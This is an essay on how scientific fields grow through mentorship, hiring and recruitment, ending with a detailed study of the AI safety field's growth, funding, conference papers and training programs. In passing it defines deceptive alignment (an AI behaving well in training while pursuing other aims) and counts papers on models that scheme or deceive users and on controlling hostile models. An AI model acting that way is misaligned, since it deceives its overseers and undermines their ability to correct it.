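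Liénard and colleagues tested two versions of this objection. Trainees might succeed because they move to a more prolific mentor after their doctorate or into a more thriving subfield. Neither move had a significant effect once the model included the mentors' records. The study did not test the more basic possibility that prolific mentors pick the most able postdocs.

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, dealt with selection more directly, using records of 37,157 scientists. They matched mentors who later won a prize with mentors who never won one but were alike on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank, from the start of their careers until the prize. A student choosing between the two before the prize would have had little visible reason to prefer the future winner.

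Students who had trained with a future prizewinner were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves, or 2.1 times as likely after adjustment for differences such as their own citations. Before adjustment, the ratio was 5.7 for students who graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize, so they could hardly have chosen their mentor because of it.

Selection could still explain part of this. Students in a department may know whose work is exciting long before it shows up in citation counts. Prizewinners can also nominate their former students. According to *The Nobel Family*, the prize committees' minutes suggest that such nominations explain at least some of the family ties among laureates.

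Ma and colleagues found that future prizewinners' students did not train significantly more or fewer students of their own than the other students did, and that both groups took first jobs at universities of similar rank. The first finding, which they treated as a check that the two groups were equally able, is their most useful one for understanding the growth of a field. An exceptional mentor may therefore improve the next generation's work without making the generation after it any larger.

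Ma and colleagues also found that students did best when they worked on topics different from their mentor's and wrote few papers with the mentor. If the topics are different enough, a mentor's most successful students count as descendants in the academic family tree but don't join the mentor's specialty.

A larger and more recent study, *Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026), matched students as well as mentors. It covered 250,838 people who earned doctorates at 312 American universities between 2006 and 2019. It compared students who had similar publication records before their doctorate, started at about the same time, attended universities of similar rank and had advisors with similar records. Students whose advisors were within ten years of their own doctorates had 27.5 percent higher odds of getting a faculty post than students whose advisors were more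 than twenty years past theirs. If 12 percent of the senior advisors' students got posts, about 15 percent of the junior advisors' students would.

This fits the finding that prolific mathematicians trained their most prolific students early. It is also good news for new specialties, whose founders are often young. But the matching may miss a lot, because many people have published nothing when they start a doctorate. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the advisors may differ in ways the data do not show. They also conclude that senior advisors are better at placing students in top universities, but the evidence is thin, because the reported advantages are in a few fields, for universities in the second and third tenths of the ranking, and most barely reach statistical significance.

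Mentors influence their students' careers and may also pass on writing habits. *Writing Style Similarity Reflects Academic Genealogy* (2026) compares the prose of 2,501 pairs of advisors and students from the mathematics database. The similarity in style remains after controlling for shared field and institution. Students may pick advisors who already write as they do, but if the similarity comes from training, it is a small founder effect.

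### More graduates than posts

Most doctoral students will not become professors, however good their mentors are. *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue, 2013) adapts R0 to mean the number of new doctorates a professor produces in a career, and puts it at 7.8 for American engineering in 2011. A retiring professor leaves one vacancy, so if the number of posts is fixed, only one in 7.8 graduates can become a professor.

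Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, repeated the calculation for 2006 to 2021. They divided each year's doctorates by the number of professors and multiplied the result by 20 years, the average length of a professor's career. The average was 8.1 doctorates per professor, which means that about one graduate in eight could get a permanent or potentially permanent post. The implied chance fell from 18.5 percent in 2006 to 10.9 percent in 2014 and then stayed between 11 and 12 percent. Architectural engineering had 2.5 doctorates per professor, while metallurgy and materials had 15.4.

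The calculation behind these chances assumes that the number of posts stays the same and that every graduate is a candidate, although many prefer other work. But direct counts are not much higher. *An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition in Canadian mechanical engineering* cites a figure for all subjects in the United States in 2015, when only 15 percent of doctoral graduates got a faculty post within three years.

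Professors train more people than are needed to replace them, partly because students do much of the research. Boothby, Milojević and colleagues argue this in *Consistent churn of early career researchers*, using the publication records of 3.5 million American researchers. Half the researchers active in a given year had first published no more than five years earlier. Between 1990 and 2010, about 126 people entered for every 100 who left. A professor may therefore have many students simply because they have a large grant and a lot of laboratory work to do.

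The number of posts also strongly affects how long a mentorship chain lasts. Suppose every professor trains eight equally good students over a career, and one professor in twenty leaves each year. A hundred professors then produce 40 graduates a year. If the number of posts is steady, there are five vacancies a year for them. If it grows by 5 percent a year, there are ten. The table shows how many of a professor's descendants become professors themselves in each of three generations.

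| Yearly change in posts | Share of graduates who get one | Average professors in the third generation | Chains with none left by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5% | 6% | 0.1 | 91% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 1 | 60% |
| +5% | 25% | 8 | 14% |
| +10% | 37.5% | 27 | 3% |

All the professors in this example teach equally well. If the number of posts stays constant, three in five chains still die out within three generations by chance, as surnames did in Galton and Watson's work. When posts grow by 10 percent a year, nearly every professor has a lasting line of academic descendants. Forsythe's students at Stanford graduated into a field that was gaining about five new doctoral departments a year, so his long line of descendants is weak evidence that he was an unusually good teacher.

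If the number of professorships is fixed, a mentor who trains sixteen students instead of eight adds eight names to the family tree but no professors to the field, because any extra posts these students win would otherwise have gone to other people's students. The calculation leaves out graduates who continue their research in companies and government laboratories. They are less likely to train doctoral students there, so their branch of the tree usually ends with them even if they stay in the field.

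### The universities that train the professors

The competition for posts is also very uneven. Clauset, Arbesman and Larremore (2015) collected the careers of 5,032 professors at all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018) reused the data in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* and report that 18 of the departments had trained half of the professors. That is an average of about 140 professors for each of the 18 departments and 13 for each of the others.

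Only 12 percent of the computer scientists worked at a department more prestigious than the one that trained them. This figure is low partly because the researchers ranked departments by how well they placed their graduates and chose the rankings with the fewest upward moves. The concentration of training does not depend on the ranking.

Other subjects are similar. *Quantifying hierarchy and dynamics in US faculty hiring and retention* (Wapman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examined 295,089 professors at 368 American universities between 2011 and 2020. Of those with American doctorates, 80 percent had trained at about a fifth of the universities. Five universities (Berkeley, Harvard, Michigan, Wisconsin–Madison and Stanford) had trained 13.8 percent. Differences in university size did not explain the inequality. The inequality also grew after hiring, because professors from universities that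 train few academics were nearly twice as likely to leave in any given year.

A founder at one of these universities can therefore expect a longer mentorship chain than an equally good teacher elsewhere. The university's prestige may help its graduates get hired, or its graduates may be better researchers. Miuccio, Liu and colleagues (2017) argue that hiring is not necessarily unfair even when graduates of prestigious universities are over-represented six-fold.

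Suppose that ability follows a bell curve, that the average graduate of a prestigious university is one standard deviation above the average graduate elsewhere, and that departments hire only people at least two standard deviations above that lower average. They will then hire 16 percent of the first group and 2.3 percent of the second, a sevenfold difference, even if they ignore where candidates studied. In that case, much of the founder's longer chain is due to the university admitting abler students.

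### How topics spread with new professors

Hiring can also bring a new topic to a department. Dyson's pupils took Feynman diagrams to the institutions that hired them, and Morgan and colleagues looked for the same process in computer science. They chose five topics and searched the titles of 200,476 papers to find who first worked on each topic in each department. A department could acquire a topic by hiring someone who had already worked on it or by having a current member take it up.

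They found 241 cases in which a topic reached a new department. New professors brought it in 88 of them, or 37 percent. In 81 percent of those, the new professor had come from a more prestigious university, which is unsurprising because most hires move from more prestigious universities to less prestigious ones.

Some of these matches would happen by chance, since departments are always hiring and professors work on many things. Morgan and colleagues therefore shuffled the paper titles at random and counted again.

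| Topic | Share of departments that acquired it by hiring | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism design | 48% | 21% |
| Incremental computation | 39% | 20% |
| Topic modeling | 35% | 23% |
| Quantum computing | 32% | 22% |
| Deep learning | 35% | 34% |

For the first four topics, hiring mattered more than chance would predict, by 10 to 27 percentage points. Even for these topics, then, hiring explains only a minority of the spread. The true share could be higher, because a search of titles misses relevant papers.

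Morgan and colleagues also simulated how ideas would spread through hiring alone. Ideas that started at prestigious universities reached more departments than equally good ideas from elsewhere, and the advantage was greatest for mediocre ideas. Very good ideas spread widely from almost anywhere. The researchers assumed that an idea's quality does not depend on where it starts, and they counted a department as having adopted an idea as soon as one person there worked on it.

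Deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI, was the exception, because departments acquired it by hiring no more often than chance would predict. Morgan and colleagues suggest that many professors took it up by themselves because it was so popular, though the study's data may also have missed some hires. If they are right, the founders of deep learning had a large influence on departments that never hired any of their students.

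## How alignment grew and where its authors came from

Like deep learning, AI alignment may have spread mostly among people who never worked with its founders. Checking this requires estimates of how many people work on alignment and how many of them have a tie to the small network that started it. Both estimates are rough, and most counts cover all of AI safety, which also includes work such as testing models for dangerous abilities or making them harder to misuse.

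### Head counts

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, measured the field in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. He listed 70 technical organizations, from university research groups to company teams, and estimated that they had about 600 active FTEs. Another 49 organizations that work on governance, policy and advocacy had about 500. In 2022 he had estimated 300 FTEs in technical work and 100 in the other group. An exponential curve fitted to his technical figures for 2010 to 2025 rises by 21 percent a year.

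For each organization, McAleese looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, and made what he called an "intuitive guess". To reconstruct earlier years, he assumed that every organization had always been as large as it was in 2025. Google DeepMind therefore counts as 30 safety researchers from 2010, the year of its founding. A reader who remembered 2015 thought at most 30 people in the world were doing such research then. McAleese's model gives about 50, which he agreed was too high.

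Inflated early figures make growth look slower than it was. The rate also depends a good deal on which figures one compares.

| Technical staff compared | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| McAleese's fitted curve, 2010–2025 | 21% |
| His 2022 estimate (300) and his 2025 estimate (600) | 26% |
| His 2025 list only: 386 people in 2022, 604 in 2025 | 16% |
| The reader's 30 people in 2015, McAleese's 604 in 2025 | 35% |

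About half of the rise in governance staff from 100 to 500 comes from new organizations. Organizations founded after 2022 employ 195 of the 489 people in his governance table. The other 294 work at organizations that already existed in 2022, when he counted only 100 people. The increase from 100 to 294 could come from hiring, or from counting more organizations or more of their staff than before.

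The technical total is probably too low. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, suggesting that McAleese kept finding people he had missed, and guessed that the true number was 50 to 100 percent higher. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had about 18 technical staff, compared with McAleese's figure of 10, and pointed out that many academics work on safety without belonging to a safety organization. McAleese had already written, in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that safety research in universities had probably grown faster than the new organizations.

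McAleese's figures for the large AI companies look especially small: 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. In March 2026, the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) gave a rough estimate of 373 full-time safety staff at those three companies and xAI, some 200 of them at OpenAI, according to a summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Using Olson's figure instead of McAleese's would bring the technical total to nearly 900. But it isn't clear what Olson counted as safety work, and a company's safety staff can include people who filter harmful requests and do no research.

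Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of the whole field for 2026. If growth continued at 21 percent, McAleese's technical figure would now be about 730. Training programs expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026 alone, so either the field is already much larger than this or many of them will not find full-time work in it.

Computer science has also grown fast. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Behind the Paper Explosion* that the number of people who posted computer science papers on the main preprint server nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, from about 156,000 to 309,000, or 19 percent a year. If McAleese's 21 percent is right, the staff of safety organizations grew only slightly faster than computer science as a whole.

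### Conference papers

Published papers provide a record that does not rely on guesses about staff. A public dataset from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. Its compilers used a language model to identify, from each title and abstract, the papers about the safety of advanced AI, as distinct from fairness or ordinary reliability.

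| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The 2026 figure will rise because it leaves out NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year. Little of the growth in safety papers comes from the conferences accepting more papers overall. If safety had kept its 2019 share, they would have accepted about 41 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744.

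Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found almost the same curve at ten conferences: 34 safety papers (0.5 percent) in 2020, 160 (1.5 percent) in 2023, 580 (4.0 percent) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025. Silva wanted to show that safety research neglects harm to Black people, and so had no obvious reason to make the field look good. But the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the ten conferences include the same three and both projects used similar definitions and models from the same company, DeepSeek.

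A broader definition shows much slower growth. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024, and reports that American output grew 66 percent over the period, or about 11 percent a year. The hundredfold rise is therefore specific to the safety of advanced models, a subject that hardly appeared at machine-learning conferences in 2019.

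Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three conferences grew more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's estimate of technical staff only doubled. Some of the gap may reflect a change in where people publish, since much safety research appears only in blog posts and reports. But dedicated researchers would have had to publish, on average, almost eight times as many conference papers to account for the whole gap. Most of the new papers more likely came from people McAleese did not count.

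### Ties to the early network

The compilers of the conference dataset also searched the author affiliations and acknowledgments in the papers' full texts for ties to a list of known safety organizations, training programs and funders. They had a language model check each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 they could retrieve had one, or 16 percent.

The yearly number of papers with a tie therefore grew 30-fold, and the number without one grew about 200-fold. The yearly total rose by 945 papers, 800 of which had no visible tie. Output from the early network still grew by an average of more than 60 percent a year over the seven years. Outsiders also supplied most of the newcomers in early computer science, but their share fell as that subject matured, while in AI safety it seems to have risen.

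With only nine papers, a share of five in nine is statistically compatible with a true share anywhere from about 20 to 85 percent. The later years make the decline more credible. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers in the whole dataset had a tie. Subtracting the 2026 papers leaves about 450 of 1,350, or a third, which is twice the share in 2026.

The search missed some ties because it looked only for listed organizations, and only on the first page and at the beginning of the acknowledgments. The compilers estimate that it missed about 10 percent of affiliations, which is far too few to explain the decline. For the share in 2026 to match that of 2019, about 530 papers would need a tie, and the search would have to have missed more than 70 percent of them.

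Ties that no such search could find are harder to allow for. A professor who learned about alignment as a student at Berkeley and now teaches elsewhere may thank only a national science agency. The professor's students would then look like outsiders, even though they are linked to the early network through their professor. On the other hand, the list includes Google DeepMind, which appears on 107 papers, and OpenAI, which appears on 74. Some of these papers' authors may have taken up safety without encouragement from the field's early members, but the papers still count as tied.

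Early researchers can also influence people who never meet them. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database that began with about 350 papers. Its maker collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of these, and used a language model to classify about 3,000 of them as safety papers. Thousands of authors have at least cited a small core of earlier work, but people often cite papers that had nothing to do with their choice of subject. The method would also miss nearly all safety papers that ignore the core, so it cannot show how common those are. The maker suspects that most of the papers come from academics who wanted something novel to publish. If so, these academics took usable problems from the early work but not much of its original purpose.

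Methods can spread in the same way. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published a paper on training AI systems with people's judgments of their behavior. This approach became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which made chatbots follow instructions. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history built from 323 dated events, found 25 preprints on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, when it was already standard practice in machine learning. Few of the people who wrote these preprints can have known the inventors. They would appear as outside entrants in any record of personal ties, like the readers of Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*, even if they would never have worked on the subject without the early researchers.

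Many of the papers may also have little to do with alignment. Across all years, the two largest topics were interpretability, which studies how models work inside (657 papers), and training models to behave as intended (457). But 584 papers, a quarter of the total, were about adversarial robustness or red-teaming, meaning how to attack models or make them withstand attack. A security researcher can publish on these without having heard of the alignment problem. Only 34 papers dealt with models that scheme against or deceive their users, and only 9 with control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is hostile. Anyone could use the published data to compare how common ties to the early network are in each topic. If the papers without a tie are mostly about attacks, then people from the early network still make up much of alignment proper, and the growth from outside was mainly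 in a neighboring field.

Most of the outsiders had probably done research before. Li and colleagues found that about three quarters of those who first posted a computer science paper on the preprint server between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. They did not study safety separately, but machine-learning conferences probably did not draw a larger share of beginners than the server did.

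It isn't clear how many of them will stay. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 20,690 people had written safety or ethics papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, but only 22 percent had written more than one. Many had entered too recently to have written a second. Among those with more than one paper, safety researchers worked mainly with other safety researchers, so the people who stay seem to form a community. Established co-authors may also help newcomers stay. Li and colleagues found that newcomers to computer science whose first paper had an established co-author were 1.37 times as likely to publish again within three years as those who started out only with other newcomers. But better students may be more likely to find established co-authors, which could explain the difference.

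### The jump from 2023 to 2024

Safety papers at the three conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, by far the steepest proportional rise in the record. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The last deadline for the 2023 conferences fell less than six months later, so 2024 was the first year in which most papers could come from projects begun after the release. The papers' content is also consistent with ChatGPT having contributed to the rise. Silva found that over these years safety research moved from understanding models toward attacking and constraining language models, which millions of people were by then using.

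Members would have had to recruit very quickly to produce such a jump. In the contagion models of other fields, newcomers trained for 1.4 to 5 years before publishing. Early alignment researchers could not have nearly quadrupled output in one year by training students, unless a large group happened to finish together. They might have done it by persuading established colleagues to change topics, which takes much less time.

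Government institutes came too late to explain the jump. Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, after the deadline for the first of the 2024 conferences had passed. They have mattered more as employers. The British and American institutes and the European AI Office, none of which existed before 2023, together account for 135 of the people in McAleese's tables.

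The timing of philanthropic funding matches the jump less clearly. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that yearly spending on technical safety by Open Philanthropy, long the field's largest funder, peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. The FTX Future Fund then gave safety projects about $32 million in half a year, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. If grants take two or three years to lead to conference papers, this money could have contributed to the jump. But interpretability, the largest topic at the conferences, had received only about $1 million in grants specifically for it. Much of the work must have had other support, such as company salaries, university posts or general grants to organizations.

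New organizations do not explain the jump in papers either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records 24 foundings in 2024, the most of any year, but notes that its search was more thorough for recent years. McAleese's technical list shows a fairly steady pace, with 14 organizations dating from 2022, 10 from 2023 and 15 from 2024. The number of papers jumped without a similar jump in specialized employers, as one would expect if most of the new authors already had jobs elsewhere.

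ChatGPT was partly a product of the alignment field itself, however. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, which early alignment researchers had helped to develop, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. If RLHF made ChatGPT good enough to become famous, the early researchers were partly responsible for some of the people it drew to safety. Another company would probably have released a popular chatbot before long, so this influence may have affected when people turned to safety more than whether they did.

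### Separating recruitment from outside causes

In Silva's figures, papers on AI ethics, which deal with matters such as discrimination and privacy, stayed at between 5 and 7 percent of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, while the share for safety rose thirteenfold. This rough comparison suggests that general public alarm after ChatGPT was not enough to explain safety's growth, since it should have increased research on AI's other harms as well. Safety had an organized network and funders, which may explain the difference, but its questions were also easier for machine-learning researchers to study with the tools they had. Almost 94 percent of safety papers rely on automated measurements of models, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers.

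Geography would help separate these explanations, as it did for Feynman diagrams. If members' recruiting drove the growth of AI safety, papers should have appeared first at universities that had employed or trained someone from the early network, and later elsewhere. If ChatGPT drove it, papers should have appeared nearly everywhere at once. The broad counts fit the second pattern somewhat better. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers, none of them a dedicated safety organization. Chinese output grew by 365 percent between 2019 and 2024, more than five times the American rate. But these counts include a lot of work that few alignment researchers would consider part of their field, so the comparison needs to be repeated with a narrower definition.

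Researchers could also apply the test that Wu and colleagues used on computer science, by counting how many authors wrote their first safety paper with someone who had already published one. Conference records contain the names, so the count would not depend on a list of organizations. But it would show only who worked with whom. To find out whether newcomers would have joined the field anyway, researchers would have to ask them or find a case in which a chance event removed the recruiter or the funding.

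The collapse of FTX was an accident of that kind. It cut off grants for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research, and some recipients had to return money. Comparing the groups that lost their funding with similar groups that kept theirs, over the following three or four years, would show how many students and papers the money had been supporting. This would measure the effect of funding, not of personal persuasion, but if the groups that lost their grants kept recruiting at the same rate, money could not have been limiting their recruitment.

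## What brought alignment researchers in

In 2020 and 2023, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) asked people in and around AI safety what had influenced their careers. Asya Bergal works there on capacity building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people. In March 2026 she used the 2023 answers to argue that many people now taking research and policy jobs at safety organizations would achieve more by bringing others into the field.

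### Bergal's argument

Bergal argues, much as Wage did fourteen years earlier, that if you give up a little research time to get an equally talented friend into the field for life, you nearly double what you achieve in a lifetime. She adds that this depends on how good your own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people as talented as you.

A month of recruiting breaks even if, on average, it leads to one extra month of equally good research. The argument can work even if recruiting seldom succeeds, as long as each recruit adds enough research.

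| The recruit... | Research added, in months of the recruiter's own work | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| stays for forty years | 480 | 1 in 480 |
| leaves after four years | 48 | 1 in 48 |
| leaves after four years and is half as productive as the recruiter | 24 | 1 in 24 |
| would have joined six months later anyway | 6 | 1 in 6 |

An enthusiastic student with many friends could easily manage one in 480, but one in six is a lot to expect from a month's work. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether recruits would have joined the field anyway.

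The table also gives no value to whatever the recruit gave up. A commenter on Bergal's essay asked why someone who had spent a decade feeding the homeless should switch to AI safety. Another replied that two doctors with a background in public health now do exceptional work on AI risk. Their example shows that such moves can go well, but public health also lost two good doctors.

Most of Bergal's evidence concerns how easy it is to influence careers. She says she has no rigorous way to compare recruiting with research, and relies on her own and her colleagues' judgment. In 2021 she divided her time between grants for technical safety research and capacity building. She later moved entirely to capacity building because she thought it several times as valuable, though she thinks technical research now offers better opportunities than it did then. Her team gave away more than $150 million in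 2025, so she has a stake in the conclusion, but she chose the job because she already believed it.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, told Bergal that such work had gone quite well in the past, but he did not know how many safety researchers could start organizations to do more of it. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt wanted researchers to spend more time on recruiting and training without giving up research. Ord similarly advised recruiters to keep doing some of the work themselves.

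### What 329 people named

The 2023 survey covered 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks, mostly from AI, or seemed likely to do so. They included employees of AI companies, staff of safety organizations and promising students. One open-ended question asked them to list the four most important influences on their current career, and some gave answers such as "my partner".

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
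|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| The training program MATS | 6 | 2% |

Sixty percent named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding.

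University groups were the most common influence, and students usually run them, so this influence came from people with little more experience than the recruits. In the phage group and the first AI laboratories, by contrast, established scientists did much of the recruiting. But the survey could easily miss the influence of individual teachers, because the published list includes only influences that at least five people named. A professor who had persuaded three respondents would not appear on it.

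Writers could influence people they never met. Six authors (the four in the table, plus Toby Ord and the blogger Scott Alexander) received 101 mentions between them. Some respondents may have named more than one, so these authors influenced at most 31 percent of the sample.

The 60 percent figure is probably too high for the field as a whole. Bergal warns that people answering a funder's survey may have had its grantees in mind, and that her team found some of them through organizations that do capacity building. To see how much the second problem can matter, suppose 1,000 people work in a field and funded programs influenced 300 of them, or 30 percent. If a survey reaches half of those 300 but only a tenth of the other 700, it will get 220 answers, and 150 of them, or 68 percent, will name a program.

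The answers also depend on memory, and a student group is easier to remember than a gradual change of mind. The survey had no comparison group. Many students attend the same groups and go into other careers, and many who stay were already interested when they came, like the students who chose to spend a summer on the phage course. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, before the sharp rise in safety papers by authors with no visible tie to the early network, so it describes a smaller and more closely connected field than today's.

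80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes part of the field's growth to advanced language models, but says the field would not have grown nearly as much without deliberate efforts to build it. It cites the same survey as evidence. 80,000 Hours was the second most common answer in that survey, and it also receives money from Bergal's team.

Some of the personal stories that Bergal collected suggest that programs mainly made people join sooner. Julian Hazell, who now makes grants for AI governance, said he would probably have entered the field anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. Catherine Brewer, another grantmaker, guessed that knowing people at Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months earlier. Even if members cause all of the field's 21 percent annual growth, bringing someone in six months sooner adds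 only about 0.6 people after ten years, roughly a tenth of what is added by recruiting someone who would not otherwise have joined.

Others thought they might not have entered the field at all. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood, joined a reading group run by Harvard's student AI safety team, where he made most of his close friends. He had worried about superintelligence since he was young but assumed it would not arrive in his lifetime. He imagined that without the club he "would have just been more depressed and confused" about what to do. Bergal chose these stories and says they are partly cherry-picked, so they show that both kinds of influence exist but not how common each is.

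### From Bostrom's book to Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn entered the field through many more steps than a survey answer can record. In his first week at university, in 2015, someone gave him Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of AI far more capable than people. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then started a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let him begin safety research on the side. He paused his doctorate and in early 2023 joined MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months. His mentor was Evan Hubinger.

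At MATS, Hobbhahn concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Nobody was testing models for it, so he founded Apollo Research to run such tests, with money from philanthropists. He has since become a mentor at MATS.

When Bergal asked what had mattered most, Hobbhahn named friends who already took AI safety seriously, the personal grants, MATS, people who encouraged him to start Apollo (including Hubinger), and the philanthropists. He did not mention the book. As with Watson, several people and funders could each claim credit for him and for everyone he later hired or trained.

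Hobbhahn is sure that Apollo would not exist without MATS, and MATS quotes him in its recruiting. But MATS did not bring him into the field, since he had been preparing for seven years and already had a research grant. Its net multiplier for Hobbhahn is therefore close to zero, although it affected what he did next. The founder of Timaeus, another research organization that came out of MATS, was less certain. Asked in MATS's 2024 alumni survey how the program had influenced Timaeus's founding, the founder began, "Very hard to say".

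### A chain from Stuart Russell's group

One chain of academic mentorship starts with Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Russell was one of Dylan Hadfield-Menell's doctoral supervisors. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at MIT, where he supervised Stephen Casper. Casper helped Max Nadeau, a Harvard student, learn practical machine learning.

According to Bergal, Nadeau had decided in high school that human-level AI was coming in his lifetime and that it was important for it to go well, but he didn't know that anyone was working on it. He gives most of the credit to Harvard's safety community and to a 2022 workshop, which he said he attended for "extremely random" reasons. Someone he met there offered him a job as a teaching assistant on a Redwood course, which led to an internship. He had planned to spend three days in California but stayed for six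 weeks. He now helps Coefficient Giving decide which technical safety research to fund. He has no doctoral students, so an academic family tree would probably end with him, but his grants may bring in more people than a professor could train.

Neel Nanda was an intern at Russell's center, but that had little to do with his joining the field. He read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction at 14, went to a rationality camp, and made friends in Cambridge's effective altruism group. He still expected to go into finance until a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to explore safety work without first being certain about it. When the pandemic made a master's degree unappealing, he nearly took a job at a trading firm but chose a year of three safety internships.

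Nanda described his internship at Russell's center as "a bit of a mess", because it was a poor fit and he worked remotely across an eight-hour time difference. He says he became sure he would stay in alignment only at Anthropic, where he worked on interpretability under Chris Olah. An academic family tree could still count him and the many people he has since mentored as Russell's descendants.

### Alumni who became mentors

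MATS doesn't seem to have published a count of its alumni who later mentored there. MATS co-director Ryan Kidd named 16 current mentors in a January 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. At least three were alumni: Hobbhahn, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, and Paul Riechers of the research group Simplex, whom MATS lists as an alumnus. Kidd was naming well-known people, so the share of alumni among all mentors may be quite different.

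The program could replace its mentors even if few fellows become mentors themselves. In summer 2026 it had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Someone who mentors one fellow in each of two cohorts a year for five years trains ten people, and only one of those ten would have to become a mentor to take that person's place.

Fellows can also spread the program without becoming mentors. Kidd was one of five participants in the pilot. During the research phase, under mentor John Wentworth, he sent an organizer a document on how to improve the program, and the organizers invited him to join them. He has helped run it since 2022, and it had trained 446 people by the time of the interview. While raising funds for 2026, Kidd reported that former staff had gone on to restart another fellowship and help other safety organizations grow.

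### More applicants than places

By late 2025, applications to MATS were growing much faster than the number of people working in the field. *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) gives figures for this, and Kidd gave somewhat lower ones in the interview two months later.

| Growth per year | November 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to be a mentor | 2.2-fold | About 1.5-fold |
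| Applications to be a fellow | 1.8-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Researchers at work | 1.25-fold | 1.25-fold |

In November, the last figure seemed to refer to the researchers MATS had placed. In January, Kidd gave it as the growth of the whole field and attributed it to McAleese, whose own curve for technical staff rises 21 percent a year.

At the November rates, applications would grow 5.8-fold in three years while the number of researchers would only about double, so applications per working researcher would triple. At the lowest January rate, that ratio would still rise by 40 percent.

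MATS accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. Of the summer 2025 applicants who completed every stage, it accepted about 7 percent. It accepted every mentor who applied in 2022 but only 27 percent of those who applied for winter 2026. For summer 2026, some 2,200 people applied to MATS and about 120, or 5.5 percent, received offers.

Application counts overstate growth in the number of interested people, because someone who applies to five programs is counted five times and because MATS had recently begun to advertise. Kidd said applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, were growing by 370 percent a year. He thought its marketing was a likely reason and said that growth rate could not last.

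One more interested person doesn't mean one more researcher. If MATS has 120 places and a new applicant wins one, somebody else loses it, and the field gains only the difference between what the two would have achieved with the place. The person who loses the place may also find another way into the field. When the acceptance rate was about 15 percent, Kidd wrote that many rejected applicants were very proficient but had no better options. He also wrote that without such programs, junior researchers would apply for grants and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor.

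MATS turns away most would-be mentors, so a shortage of them cannot explain the low acceptance rate. Kidd thinks the main obstacle comes later, when graduates look for jobs. Employers told him they had money and work but could not find people who were good enough. In fast-growing teams, the scarcest resource is often managers' time. One manager in Anthropic's alignment group had as many as 18 direct reports. Employers therefore want recruits who can soon lead a team, since each one makes room for several more people. A recruit who needs a lot of supervision may take up time that a manager would have given to somebody else.

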